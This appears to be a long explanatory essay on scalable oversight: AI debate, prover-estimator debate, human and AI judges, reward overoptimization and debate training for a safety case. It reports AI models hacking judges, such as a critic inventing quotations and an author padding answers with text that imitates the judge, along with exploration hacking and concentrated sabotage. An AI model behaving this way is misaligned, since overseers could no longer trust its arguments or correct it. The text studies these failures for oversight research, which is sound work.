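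The objection applies more to some disputes about the ten-page safety argument than to others. A dispute about how the AI combined several hundred experiments into one probability may come down to a calculation that a reviewer can redo. But if the dispute is about whether a model's behavior in tests indicates how it will behave when the stakes are real, the reviewer has to make a judgment, and nobody has written rules for making it.

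### Flaws that neither side can find

Even when everyone agrees on the rules, a debate can fail if the opponent can't locate the error. In the prime-counting debate, the opponent had to know which half contained it. Suppose an AI claims instead that a certain 600-digit number is prime because nothing from 2 up to its square root divides it. The opponent runs a quick standard test and learns that the number isn't prime, so it must have a divisor in that range. But the test doesn't identify the divisor, and finding it could be far beyond any existing computer. When the first AI splits the range and says that neither half contains a divisor, the opponent has to guess which half to challenge. Reaching a single number takes about 1,000 halvings, so the opponent will almost certainly guess wrong somewhere. The judge then checks one number, correctly finds that it doesn't divide the large one, and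 declares the wrong side the winner.

Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. Both sides may know that it contains a flaw, but neither can find it. Beth Barnes described the problem in 2020, after such arguments appeared in experiments. The original theory had avoided the problem by assuming that debaters have unlimited computing power. Ngo was not too discouraged, because the experiments used physics questions that sometimes confuse even people with doctorates. He also thought specialists might learn to refute the misleading arguments with a few weeks of practice.

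An opponent also fails to find a flaw when there isn't one. If the judge sides with the author whenever the opponent finds no flaw, obfuscated arguments win, but if the judge sides with the opponent, long and correct arguments lose.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to reduce this problem. One AI, the prover, breaks its argument into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, only has to give each claim a probability. The prover must then pick a probability that is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that claim. If neither side can find a mistake, the estimator wins. In the example of the 600-digit number, the estimator can spread its suspicion over both halves of the range, and a prover that doesn't know where the divisor is can't show that either probability is wrong. Brown-Cohen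 and colleagues prove that the estimator can always find probabilities that the prover can't tell from the truth, using not much more computation than the prover.

An estimator can also defeat some correct arguments. Suppose an argument needs 100 claims, all of them true, and the estimator gives each a probability of 99 percent. The prover will struggle to show that any of these estimates is too low. But if the claims are independent, the estimates imply only a 37 percent chance that all 100 are true, so the argument fails.

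The prover needs a stable argument to win, one whose conclusion changes little when the probabilities of its claims change slightly. Suppose an argument has 100 claims and its conclusion holds as long as at least 90 are true. If each claim is 99 percent likely to be true, one is false on average, so the chance that more than ten are false is at most one in eleven, even if the claims tend to fail together. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare this to a programmer who supplies many tests. A reviewer may doubt any single test but still conclude from all of them that the program probably works.

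Stability affects only how useful the method is. An honest estimator can defeat false arguments on average even when they are unstable, but the method will also reject a true claim if the prover can't find a stable argument for it. By this standard, a ten-page argument that depends on one long chain of steps deserves less trust than a ten-page argument with several lines of evidence, any one of which could fail without changing the conclusion. A July 2026 revision of the prover-estimator paper corrected an error in its main theorem. Three researchers, now co-authors, had found the error in the definition of stability.

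### When people judge debates

Researchers often test debate with real judges by comparing it with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer and the judge questions it. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes the early results, which were mixed. In 2022, debates of one or two turns didn't help people answer hard questions about a text. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy when only the debaters could read the text. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debates between AIs with information hidden from the judge also helped weaker AI judges, and that making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate. The same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues found that without hidden information, debate wasn't consistently better than letting the judge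 answer alone. Some of the early gains therefore probably came from debaters telling judges facts they hadn't seen.

Carro and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments such as supersonic aircraft and images of black holes. In five experiments, they collected 507 judgments from people who were not experts, and they hid no text from these judges. About half of the judges began with a false general belief, for example that no supersonic aircraft had ever existed. Each judge chose a statement from a pair, read three rounds of argument by Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. In the debates, a separate copy of the model defended each statement. In consultancy, a single copy defended either the true or the false one, and the judge could ask it questions.

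| Procedure | Right before | Right after | Average confidence before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy, 80 people | 51.3% | 48.8% | 57 → 73 |
| Debate, 92 people | 41.3% | 57.6% | 58 → 68 |
| Debate, majority vote in 72 groups of three | 43.1% | 62.5% | 58 → 68 |
| Debate, votes weighted by confidence, same groups | 45.8% | 65.3% | 58 → 68 |

After the debates, 19 of the 92 people had switched from the false statement to the true one, and only four had switched the other way. After consultancy, 16 of 80 had switched to the true statement and 18 to the false one, yet their confidence rose more than it did after debate. Final accuracy was 57.6 percent after debate and 48.8 percent after consultancy, a difference that could be due to chance, so the direction in which people changed their minds is better evidence for debate.

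Judges who began with a false general belief improved the most, from 20 to 44 percent correct, but were still wrong more often than right. Judges who were confident after a debate were also right more often. In a larger pool who had read debates, 61 percent of all judges were right, compared with 74 percent of those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100.

A judge deciding how much to trust a debate needs these results as likelihood ratios. If judges are right 57.6 percent of the time and err equally often in both directions, their verdict has a ratio of 57.6 to 42.4, or about 1.4. A favorable verdict would then raise someone's belief from 20 percent to only 25 percent. The weighted vote has a ratio of about 1.9, which would raise the same 20 percent to 32 percent. Debate improved these people's judgment, but not nearly enough to justify a dangerous decision.

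### When the judge already knows what the AI thinks

In the consultancy experiment, the AI argued for the false statement half the time, so a person who always believed it would be right only half the time. In practice, an AI is usually right, and its reviewers know this. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) studied this situation in *Confirmation Bias* with 106 freelancers, who each answered 48 questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. For each question, they saw an answer from a version of GPT-4, which they knew was usually but not always correct, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half of the participants also received research suggestions from the same model.

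The group with suggestions got 73 percent of the answers right and the other group 74 percent. Someone who had accepted every answer from the AI without any research would have got 75 percent. After their research, people in both groups were more confident in the AI's answer, even when it was wrong. Their comments suggest that this was partly because some had looked for anything that contradicted the AI, found nothing, and concluded that it must be right. But someone who doesn't know the subject will often find nothing in 20 minutes, whether or not the answer is correct.

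In a smaller experiment with 192 people and an older model, Recchia and colleagues also tried very short debates, in which participants read one argument for each answer. Participants were right 73 percent of the time, and the AI alone was right 75 percent of the time. The experiment didn't include longer debates, so its results don't contradict those of Carro and colleagues. But they show that a procedure can look good compared with an AI that is wrong half the time and still be no better than trusting an AI that is usually right.

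Recchia and colleagues also reanalyzed a 2022 experiment in which people working with an AI had done better than either people or the AI alone. On factual questions, participants were less accurate after longer conversations. One explanation is that they answered the questions they knew and accepted the AI's answer to the rest. That strategy works as long as people know some things the AI doesn't, but it doesn't help them catch the AI's mistakes on questions they can't answer themselves.

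Reviewers can guard against some of this bias by writing down their own estimate before they learn the AI's conclusion. In a debate, the laboratory can hide which side the AI favored before it was assigned one. Neither precaution works if reviewers can guess the AI's view, and reviewers of a safety argument will usually assume the AI thinks the new model is safe.

### When the judge is another AI

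People are slow and expensive, so laboratories would like weaker AI systems to judge some of the debates. This worked unreliably in experiments by Carro and colleagues. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 percent after it read debates, but Claude Sonnet 4 seemed to get worse, falling from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. The larger models already knew most of the answers, so they had little to learn from the debates.

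*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when debate helps an AI judge. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, and a critic could agree or disagree with it. In three of five combinations of models, the judge was clearly more accurate with the critic than when the proposer defended its solution alone. The rate at which the judge accepted wrong solutions fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the rate at which it rejected correct ones hardly changed.

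In those three combinations, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked the solution much less often once there was a critic, summarizing the critic's objections as testimony. Five combinations are too few to establish a rule, and because both conditions failed together, the experiment can't show which one matters more. Removing the later rounds made no measurable difference, so a single independent critique provided most of the benefit.

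Debaters who must each defend a fixed answer can't admit that the other is right. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead asked two AIs to find the crux of their disagreement and let either one change its answer. The test used 620 expert-level questions on which two strong models disagreed. Weak AI judges were right 62.1 percent of the time after these discussions, compared with 49.2 percent after debates and 57.0 percent after reading two separate opinions. Somewhat stronger judges did slightly better with debate.

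The judges contributed little to this success. The two models agreed in at least 96 percent of cases, and one of the judges accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607. A judge who always believed the more accurate model in each pair would have been right 64.6 percent of the time. When the two models agreed on a wrong answer, almost nothing could correct it. Jiang and colleagues call this an agreement trap. They also assume that the models are generally reliable and follow instructions. So a laboratory could use such discussions to get better answers from AIs it already trusts, but not to find out whether an AI can be trusted.

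### Steering a debate toward the judge's mistakes

Many small checks can average out a judge's random errors, but a debate often ends with the judge checking a single question, and the debaters influence which one. Suppose a judge answers 99 percent of small questions correctly, and a dishonest debater can steer the debate toward any of 100 of them. If the judge's errors are spread over the questions at random, the judge has a 63 percent chance of being wrong about at least one of the 100. A debater who knows which question the judge gets wrong can win by steering the debate to it.

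Exploiting a judge's systematic errors in this way is called judge hacking. In the talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris (2026), a cognitive scientist at AISI, warned that debaters can steer arguments toward the judge's blind spots. A truthful opponent may notice this and still lose, because the mistake seems correct to the judge.

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) proposes a debate that tolerates a limited number of such errors. It assumes that people answer at most a small fraction ε of questions wrongly, but nobody knows which ones. The opponent may therefore pick any set of questions up to that fraction and replace the judge's answers with its own. The author wins only if its argument survives whichever answers the opponent replaces. With 10,000 equally common questions and ε at 1 percent, the opponent could replace 100 answers.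 To keep the opponent from choosing these during the debate, Irving suggests saving a copy of it at the start. The judge can ask this copy which answers it would reject, and can test it on a sample of questions to check that it doesn't reject too many.

Wei Dai asked how anyone could set ε, since measuring how often people are wrong requires knowing the right answers, and nobody knows them for many of the questions that matter. Wei Dai also doubted that important arguments could survive the rule, because any single dispute depends on only a tiny fraction of all possible questions, and the opponent could replace every answer relevant to it. In the example above, an argument that rests on 50 answers would always lose.

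Irving replied that researchers could sometimes estimate ε by comparing people's ordinary answers with those of larger, more expert teams that take more time. They could also raise ε until the AI stopped making useful progress and then lower it a little. Irving admitted that the second option isn't very good. It would show how cautious a laboratory can be while the AI still makes useful progress, which may be less cautious than it needs to be.

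Irving had also pointed out that people might be wrong about only 1 percent of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters could end up asking strange questions that nearly all fall within that 1 percent. The laboratory can see which questions come up in debates, but it can't infer how often people answer them correctly from their accuracy on ordinary questions.

### Asking a jury

Another remedy is to have several people judge the same debate. If nine jurors are each right 60 percent of the time and their errors are independent, the chance that at least five are right is

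the sum, for k from 5 to 9, of C(9, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4⁹⁻ᵏ,

where C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose k jurors from nine. This comes to 73 percent. With 99 jurors it is about 98 percent.

Suppose the jurors share a bias that makes each of them right only 40 percent of the time on a particular question. The majority in a jury of nine is then right only 27 percent of the time, and in a jury of 99 only about 2 percent. A larger jury makes the result worse, which is why Voudouris calls juries a partial remedy. A jury that does well on ordinary questions can also do badly in debates, because a dishonest debater will look for questions on which the jurors share a bias.

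The human votes in the table look more like the first case. After reading debates, about 59 percent of the individual judges in these experiments were right. Three independent judges with that accuracy would reach a correct majority about 63 percent of the time, close to the 62.5 percent that Carro and colleagues found. Most of the improvement in the table therefore came from the debate, and the vote added a few points. The researchers formed these groups afterwards, from judgments people gave before any discussion. When people then discussed a debate in small groups, their accuracy stayed at about 62 or 63 percent while their confidence rose from 66 to 71.

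Juries of AI judges came closer to the second case. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 that had to agree on a verdict, discussion lowered accuracy from 49 to 44 percent. When agreement was optional, judges in the minority gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones. In panels of seven judges drawn from different models, discussion raised accuracy from 58 to 64 percent. Those panels also gave the judges different personas, so it's unclear whether the mix of models caused the improvement. A laboratory that wants a jury should still choose models that make different mistakes, and should collect their votes before they talk.

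### When to ask for an opponent

Reviewers should usually ask a second AI for a single critique, which takes little effort and may provide most of the benefit of a longer debate. The critique is most useful when the second AI can find errors that the reviewers would miss and raise objections that they can check. For example, if it objects that an experiment in the ten pages used a test file with a revealing name, a reviewer can look at the file. But if it objects only that the evidence is too weak, the reviewers have to choose between two well-written opinions.

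The opponent also needs a reason to look for flaws. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition between human parties is more informative when their interests are sufficiently opposed. If a model had the goal of getting an unsafe successor deployed, two copies of it would have no reason to expose each other's lies, even if the laboratory told them to argue opposite sides.

When the opponent wins, the ten-page argument may have a real flaw, or the opponent may have persuaded the reviewers that a sound step was wrong. Even a real flaw doesn't show that the new model is dangerous, because the author may be able to repair the argument or find a better one.

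When the author wins, the reviewers know only that this opponent didn't convince them of a flaw. Suppose they think there is a 30 percent chance that the ten pages contain a serious flaw. If the opponent exposes such flaws 80 percent of the time and wrongly defeats 10 percent of sound arguments, surviving the debate lowers the chance of a flaw to about 9 percent. If it exposes only 20 percent of flaws, the chance falls to about 28 percent. If the argument is obfuscated, the opponent may have almost no chance of exposing the flaw, and the reviewers learn almost nothing from the author's win.

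## Training systems to be right when raters cannot tell

The laboratory that asked for the ten pages can also change how it trains its AI to write them. But training needs a score, and on questions that nobody can check, the easiest score to collect is approval. Approval and accuracy often rise together at first, but later approval may keep rising while accuracy falls. A developer needs the ground truth to plot both and stop training when accuracy peaks, because approval alone may rise the same way before and after that point.

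### Finding the peak

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* measured this turning point in 2022 by treating a large reward model's scores as correct by definition. The researchers trained smaller reward models on the large model's preference labels, then optimized a language model against the smaller ones. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell.

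When the language model wrote n drafts and a small reward model picked the best, the true gain was close to

d(α − βd), with d² = log n − (n − 1)/n,

where d² is the KL divergence from the original model, and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and has vanished at twice that distance. Reinforcement learning followed a slightly different curve, d(α − β log d), which also peaks and then falls. The researchers chose the first formula using searches of up to 1,000 drafts, and its predictions held up to 60,000.

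This suggests that a developer could calculate when to stop, but measuring α and β requires the true scores. If α is 1, the best number of drafts to search is about 1,400 when β is 0.2 and about 150 when β is 0.25.

Larger reward models and more ratings reduced the damage. Collecting fresh ratings during training should help too. By the researchers' calculation, splitting the training into k rounds with new ratings adds βd log k to the final true score. But these remedies are for a reward model that predicts its raters' judgments incorrectly. If the raters themselves are wrong, new ratings will repeat their mistake. The experiments did not test this second problem, because the large reward model that stood in for the raters was correct by definition.

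### Watching for the turn with a second judge

Many developers now replace human raters with an AI judge, a method called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). The judge often works from a rubric, a written list of criteria for a good answer. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models this way. Every 20 training steps, a stronger judge that cost 20 times as much to run graded the models' answers.

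On medical questions, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31 percent around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score rose to 72 percent. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by about 22 points from its peak within 600 steps. If the stronger judge were only stricter by a constant amount, its scores would be lower but would not decline during training. A developer can therefore treat the divergence as a sign to stop training.

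Yang and colleagues also tried ignoring a random 30 to 50 percent of the criteria at each step, so that the model could not rely on satisfying the same ones. The largest model still fell by 16 to 18 points on science questions, compared with 21.5 points without this change.

The warning also depends on the two judges having different blind spots. If the same bad argument fools both, their scores rise together and the developer sees nothing wrong. Similarly, *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) argues that using several reward models at once reduces reward hacking but does not eliminate it, because the models share systematic errors.

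A developer also cannot assume that a number of training steps that was safe before will be safe again. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave AI judges known biases and recorded when a model began to exploit them. In a task about following instructions, the model began exploiting a preference for certain words around step 116, for a certain format around step 301 and for self-praise around step 478. In two of eight combinations of task and bias, it never exploited the bias.

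The model found a bias sooner when the behavior the judge favored also tended to appear in good answers. Training on good answers then made that behavior more common, until the model could earn extra reward from it. Developers may therefore mistake the earliest exploitation for ordinary improvement.

Researchers have therefore looked for training signals that stay correlated with the truth for longer during training. The table lists the main options and, for each, one way to tell when it is failing.

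| Method | What training rewards | A sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable questions | Correct answers where someone knows the truth | Low accuracy on a checkable subject left out of training |
| Single steps | Each step that a judge accepts | False conclusions whose steps all passed |
| Readable arguments | Arguments that a weaker checker can evaluate | The checker accepts more arguments for answers known to be false |
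| Limited search | Approval, up to some limit | A stronger judge's score falls while approval rises |
| Penalties | Approval, minus a penalty if the answer later proves wrong | Wrong answers win more approval on questions that look uncheckable |
| Debate | Convincing a judge despite a critic | The judge gets worse at telling right answers from wrong ones |

Checking for nearly all these signs requires some questions with known answers. A laboratory can keep a set of them for testing even if it can't build its whole training program from them.

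### Training on questions with known answers

The most direct option is to train on mathematics, code and other checkable subjects and hope that the model will be just as careful elsewhere. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, gives some reason for caution. The researchers trained a model on competition-style mathematics problems, rewarding correct final answers in some runs and solutions that convinced a weaker AI judge in others.

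The model did much better on the training problems than on new ones when it was rewarded for correct answers, but the gap was much smaller when the judge gave the reward, because whatever had convinced the judge in training usually worked on new problems. This contrast was stronger when the model trained on only a fifth of the problems. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's weaknesses may be similar across all questions, while mathematical skills are more specific to each problem. If so, a model could learn to exploit its judge from a fairly small number of questions and then do so on any question.

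Accuracy did carry over to new problems to some extent, and the model trained on correct answers still reached the highest accuracy on them. In another run, the model learned from the true answers to classify solutions as right or wrong, and did reasonably well on solutions it had not seen. But all these problems came from the same collection of competition problems, and going from those to questions about the safety of a new model is a much larger jump.

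A laboratory could test part of that jump by keeping one checkable subject out of training. For example, it could train its AI on mathematics and code, then ask for arguments about models in which researchers have planted faults. If its arguments were correct, that would support trusting the AI on similar questions, though less strongly if the AI could tell that it was being tested and that researchers already knew the answers.

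### Rewarding steps and readable arguments

A model can reach a right answer through bad reasoning, and rewarding the answer then reinforces that reasoning. A developer can instead have a judge score each step. Suppose an argument has 20 steps, and the judge passes 98 percent of sound steps and 10 percent of bad ones. A sound argument passes all 20 steps about 67 percent of the time, and an argument with one bad step does so about 7 percent of the time.

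Those figures describe the judge before training. If the judge always passes one kind of bad step, training will favor arguments that use it, and those arguments will pass 68 percent of the time.

Kenton and colleagues told their model to write solutions in short, numbered steps, but the judge gave one verdict on the final answer instead of scoring each step. Accuracy peaked lower than with free-form solutions and then fell faster. The researchers suspect that following the format used some of the capacity the model needed for mathematics. They also showed the judge two solutions and asked which was better, hoping that a correct solution would expose a wrong one. The model learned to exploit the judge even faster, because the judge often chose for reasons other than correctness.

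A related idea is to train models to write arguments that a weaker checker can follow. Elasky and colleagues describe a 2024 method in which Kirchner and colleagues repeatedly trained models to write solutions that a small checking model could evaluate. If this works, the reviewers of the ten pages might be able to partly check the argument themselves. But Elasky and colleagues point out that the method aims to make reasoning readable, not to make conclusions true.

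A readable argument makes mistakes easier to find if the checker can recognize them. Otherwise, the training may teach the model to make only mistakes that the checker misses. Developers can test for this by regularly asking the current model to argue for answers they know are false. If the checker accepts more of these arguments as training goes on, the model is learning to convince the checker of false answers, even if its writing has become clearer.

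### Limiting the search

If optimization eventually does harm, a developer can do less of it. RLHF usually tries to limit optimization by penalizing the model for moving away from the original model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found that, in its experiments, this penalty acted only like early stopping. The true score settled sooner but was no higher than an unpenalized model's at the same distance from the original. The researchers warned that the result might differ under other training settings.

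In 2016, AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed a different kind of limit, called a quantilizer. Instead of taking the highest-scoring output, a quantilizer picks one at random from the top fraction q of what the original model would write. This makes no output more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the original model, so the average harm is at most 1/q times the original model's.

In the earlier case, one draft in 10,000 is false but outscores every sound one. If the laboratory uses a quantilizer, which picks at random from the top-scoring 1 percent, it gets a false draft 1 percent of the time, however many drafts the AI writes. If it picks the highest-scoring of 10,000 drafts, it gets a false one 63 percent of the time. The chosen draft's true value averages about 1.87 with the quantilizer. Picking the highest-scoring draft gives an average of 2.07 from 1,000 drafts but only 1.00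 from 10,000.

A quantilizer is therefore a little worse than a search of the right size and much better than one that is too large, which makes it a good choice for a laboratory that doesn't know the right size. The laboratory still has to choose q, and the risk depends on how common the dangerous drafts are. If one draft in 1,000 is dangerous, picking from the top 1 percent gives a dangerous draft 10 percent of the time. Even if the risk were only 1 percent per decision, a laboratory that used the method for 100 decisions would probably accept at least one false argument.

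The guarantee is also relative to the original model. If that model writes misleading arguments, perhaps because earlier training rewarded approval, a random choice among its highest-scoring drafts will often be misleading too. A quantilizer keeps a strong search from making the arguments much worse, but it can't supply knowledge the original model lacks.

### Penalizing undeserved approval

Another proposal is to penalize a model for persuading people of false claims. Raters judge its arguments as usual, but the model loses reward when an answer they approved turns out to be provably wrong. The aim is an AI that is good at being right but bad at persuading people of anything false, whereas ordinary training on approval tends to produce the opposite.

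Suppose a model gets a reward of 1 for each answer the raters approve, but −9 if that answer is later proved wrong. If every wrong answer is eventually found, the model gains on average from convincing the raters only when it is more than 90 percent sure, which is also the threshold for a judge with the same gains and losses. Training then favors arguing forcefully when the model is that sure and sounding doubtful otherwise.

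If only some wrong answers are exposed, the incentive weakens. A wrong answer with a chance q of exposure earns 1 − 10q on average, so convincing the raters of a falsehood is still rewarded on average whenever q is below 10 percent. In moral philosophy, q may be close to zero. The proposal would then depend on the same hope as training on checkable questions, that the model will carry over a habit it learned where exposure was likely.

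The proposal's author doubts it would work and isn't sure whether it would reduce or increase risk overall. One concern is that a model might only pretend to be unpersuasive to earn the reward. It could write weak arguments for false answers when it expected a later check, and use its full persuasive ability when it didn't. Developers could look for this by secretly including questions that seem uncheckable but have known answers.

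### Training with a critic

In all the methods so far, the judge has no help evaluating the model's answers. In debate training, a second AI earns reward by pointing out the first one's mistakes, so a trick that fools the judge may stop working once the critic learns to expose it. A 2023 attempt failed to make judges significantly more accurate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported the first success, but the researchers assigned the debaters the answers they had to defend, half of which were wrong.

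Kenton and colleagues let the author choose its own answer. They used the following procedure:

1. A model solves a mathematics problem and writes out its solution.
2. The same model, now acting as the critic, reads the solution and argues that it is wrong.
3. A weaker AI judge reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct.
4. The author's reward is the share of votes in its favor, and the critic's reward is the rest.

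The debaters came from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training. On its own, the judge solved about two-thirds of the problems. The author started slightly below that level and soon passed it, as a new AI might pass the older one that supervises it.

The researchers chose mathematics because they knew the answers. In the runs with a judge, they kept the answers out of training and used them only to measure the results. Without known answers, they could not have distinguished a better author from a more persuasive one.

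They measured the judge by the correlation between its verdicts and the truth, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relation. Without a critic, this correlation fell steadily while the author's reward rose. The author learned to skip steps, use authoritative language and declare problems flawed. By 30 percent of the way through training, about 90 percent of its solutions also contained comments that imitated the judge or the critic. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 to 500 words and became more superficial.

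With a critic, the judge remained reliable for much longer and the author stopped showing most of these habits, though it still took shortcuts.

| Training signal | Peak accuracy on new problems | Later in training |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Accuracy falls while reward rises |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% | Accuracy stays near its peak |
| Correct answers | 77.3% | Accuracy levels off |

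Training with true answers raised peak accuracy 4.7 points above training with the judge alone. Debate achieved 2.1 points of that gain, or about 45 percent. That is modest, but the practical benefit of debate is larger. Only someone with the answers could have known to stop judge-only training at its peak of 72.6 percent. A developer without them would probably have trained too long and ended up with a worse model. With debate, the stopping point mattered much less.

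The comparison rests on three runs without a critic, four runs with a critic and one run with correct answers. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their 99.9 percent probability that debate had the higher peak is too high, because repeated attempts at the same problem tend to succeed or fail together. Debate also needed more training to reach its peak, because half of each batch went to the critic and the learning rate was a quarter as high.

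In another experiment, the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its replies to under fifty words. The author exploited this judge sooner. Letting the author answer the critic recovered most of the lost accuracy, bringing it close to that of the stronger judge given a single critique. Extra rounds had made no measurable difference when Elasky and colleagues tested debate without training, so their value may depend on the judge being weak or on the training.

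Kenton and colleagues also told the author to give wrong answers on purpose. Training overrode the instruction, and the author solved problems about as well as before. This is a mild test, as they note. An instruction in a prompt is easy to train away, but a model that had acquired a hidden aim during its own training might keep it.

### A critic that fools the judge

Training did not make the critic honest. It had instructions to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. But it earned reward only when the judge rejected the author's answer, and by the end it rarely conceded that a solution was correct. It found some real gaps but also quibbled over the wording of problems. Against the weakened judge, it invented quotations and falsely claimed that the author had misread the question.

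In preliminary runs without a length limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favored long replies. The author's accuracy then collapsed. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words prevented this. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably end in judge hacking unless developers restrict the players in some way like this.

A word limit can also prevent a good objection, since a critic may need more than 150 words to explain why an interpretation of a model's internal computations is wrong. Even a critic that can recognize the correct answer may fail to convince the judge of it. When the researchers rewarded the critic for leading the judge to the correct verdict, it improved only slowly, although the same model could learn to recognize correct solutions. They suspect that the judge changed its verdicts too rarely or too inconsistently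 for the critic to learn from them.

In the blog post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton say they tolerate a dishonest critic because they would discard it after training and keep only the author's first answer. They compare the critic to a defense attorney who argues as strongly as possible whatever the facts. This is reasonable as long as true objections work better than false ones. If false objections work equally well, training rewards the author no more for being right than for being wrong.

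Another team, whose experiments Kenton and colleagues discuss, trained debaters on easier mathematics problems with a much smaller model as judge. The author's accuracy rose more than it did when the author trained without a critic. But the judge became much worse, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh language. In longer debates it sometimes agreed with the author at first, then called the solution incorrect in its last turn, when the author could no longer reply.

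An author can keep improving under such a judge if the judge still accepts correct solutions more often than wrong ones. For example, if it accepts 20 percent of correct solutions and 5 percent of wrong ones, training will still favor correct solutions. That is enough to train an author in mathematics, but the laboratory could not use the judge's verdicts to decide which answers to believe.

Kenton and colleagues attribute the different results partly to the problems each team used. The other team's model could already solve most of its problems, so the team limited how much it could reason, whereas their own model still had to learn both to solve and to criticize. The other team's critic could also write several times as much per turn, which may have given it more room to mislead. It is hard to say which difference mattered because the other team reported results from only one random starting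 point.

Researchers also disagree about whether the critic needs training. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, a fixed critic did no better than no critic, and they concluded that the author and critic must learn together. In other experiments, which imitated training by selecting the best of many outputs, improving the critic added little. If a fixed critic is enough, debate training takes less compute and the critic has no chance to learn the judge's weaknesses, but the author could learn the critic's weaknesses.

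The largest uncertainty is whether debate works on subjects without clear answers. A critic can point to a line in a mathematical proof that doesn't follow, but in a dispute over how much an experiment reveals about a model's behavior, a judge may find it much harder to tell a sound objection from one that only seems sound. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest testing such tasks by using a more powerful AI judge's verdicts in place of known correct answers. That would show whether debate helps a weak judge agree with a stronger one, but not whether the stronger one is right.

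### What a safety case would have to prove

Suppose debate training worked well in experiments. A laboratory would still need an argument that the resulting system was safe to use. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what that argument would have to contain. They imagine an AI that does research inside a company, in a data center with no outside connection. It works for about 12 hours, sends out a paper and then starts afresh. The danger they concentrate on is sabotage, such as faked results. Their safety case makes four claims:

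1. Training has found close to the best possible way to play the debate game.
2. A system that plays this well gives wrong answers in only a small share of cases.
3. That share stays small while the system is in use.
4. A system that is wrong so rarely cannot cause unacceptable harm.

The first claim needs more evidence than a score that has stopped rising. Kenton and colleagues matched earlier and later versions of the author and critic against each other and found that both seemed to stop improving by about 40 percent of the way through training. But the two may have settled on poor strategies that neither could improve alone. A model could also avoid trying a strategy so that training never reinforces it, which researchers call exploration hacking. For example, a critic might never raise a strong objection, to keep people from learning about it.

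Buhl and colleagues want guarantees that a model isn't holding back in this way, but say nobody yet knows how to get robust ones. One of their ideas is to freeze the author and train the critic further. If the author's reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that the author wasn't relying on arguments that a better-trained critic could defeat. The evidence is limited because the critic may also hold back during the extra training.

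The second claim is that honest play wins. Buhl and colleagues compare a debate with an imaginary process in which a person judges every possible argument and counterargument. The debate must reach nearly the same answers as this process, and the process must be mostly right. Obfuscated arguments threaten the first condition. Prover-estimator debate may avoid this problem, but it gives useful answers only when an argument is stable.

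The imaginary process could also be wrong. Some correct judgments, such as an experienced researcher's sense of which project will succeed, may be hard to defend in explicit steps. A false argument might change the meaning of a word between steps, and a judge who saw only one step would miss the change. The people who judge the last steps may also share a bias. Buhl and colleagues expect good human judgments to be among the hardest parts to secure. Testing people on questions with known answers would help, but the results might not carry over to questions without them.

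The protocol has also had problems in practice. *When Debate Fails*, by Guan and Hou, reports the first complete test of prover-estimator debate with language models trained with reinforcement learning. It describes misaligned incentives, even though Guan and Hou had carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions.

To support the third claim, the laboratory would keep judging the system's work by debate and retraining it during use. A system that began to behave differently after its initial training would face the same pressure to be truthful as before. This should work if the laboratory retrains often enough and can survive the mistakes in between. It offers no protection against a single disastrous mistake, because the retraining would come too late.

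The fourth claim depends on how many bad actions it takes to do serious damage. Suppose the AI takes 1,000 actions in one run and gets 1 percent of them wrong. If sabotage needs 30 bad actions and errors are independent, the chance of reaching 30 in one run is about one in five million. But an AI trying to do damage could concentrate its errors, behaving perfectly in most runs and making 30 bad choices in an important one, and still have an average error rate below 1 percent. Buhl and colleagues therefore assume that the system starts afresh after every run and cannot coordinate with its other runs. They would also put each finished paper through repeated debates before anyone used it.

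In 2025, Buhl and colleagues concluded that the argument was not strong with the techniques then available. The DeepMind experiments have since shown that debate training can protect a judge in at least one subject. The experiments did not provide guarantees against exploration hacking or measure how often people would misjudge the last steps of a debate about AI research.

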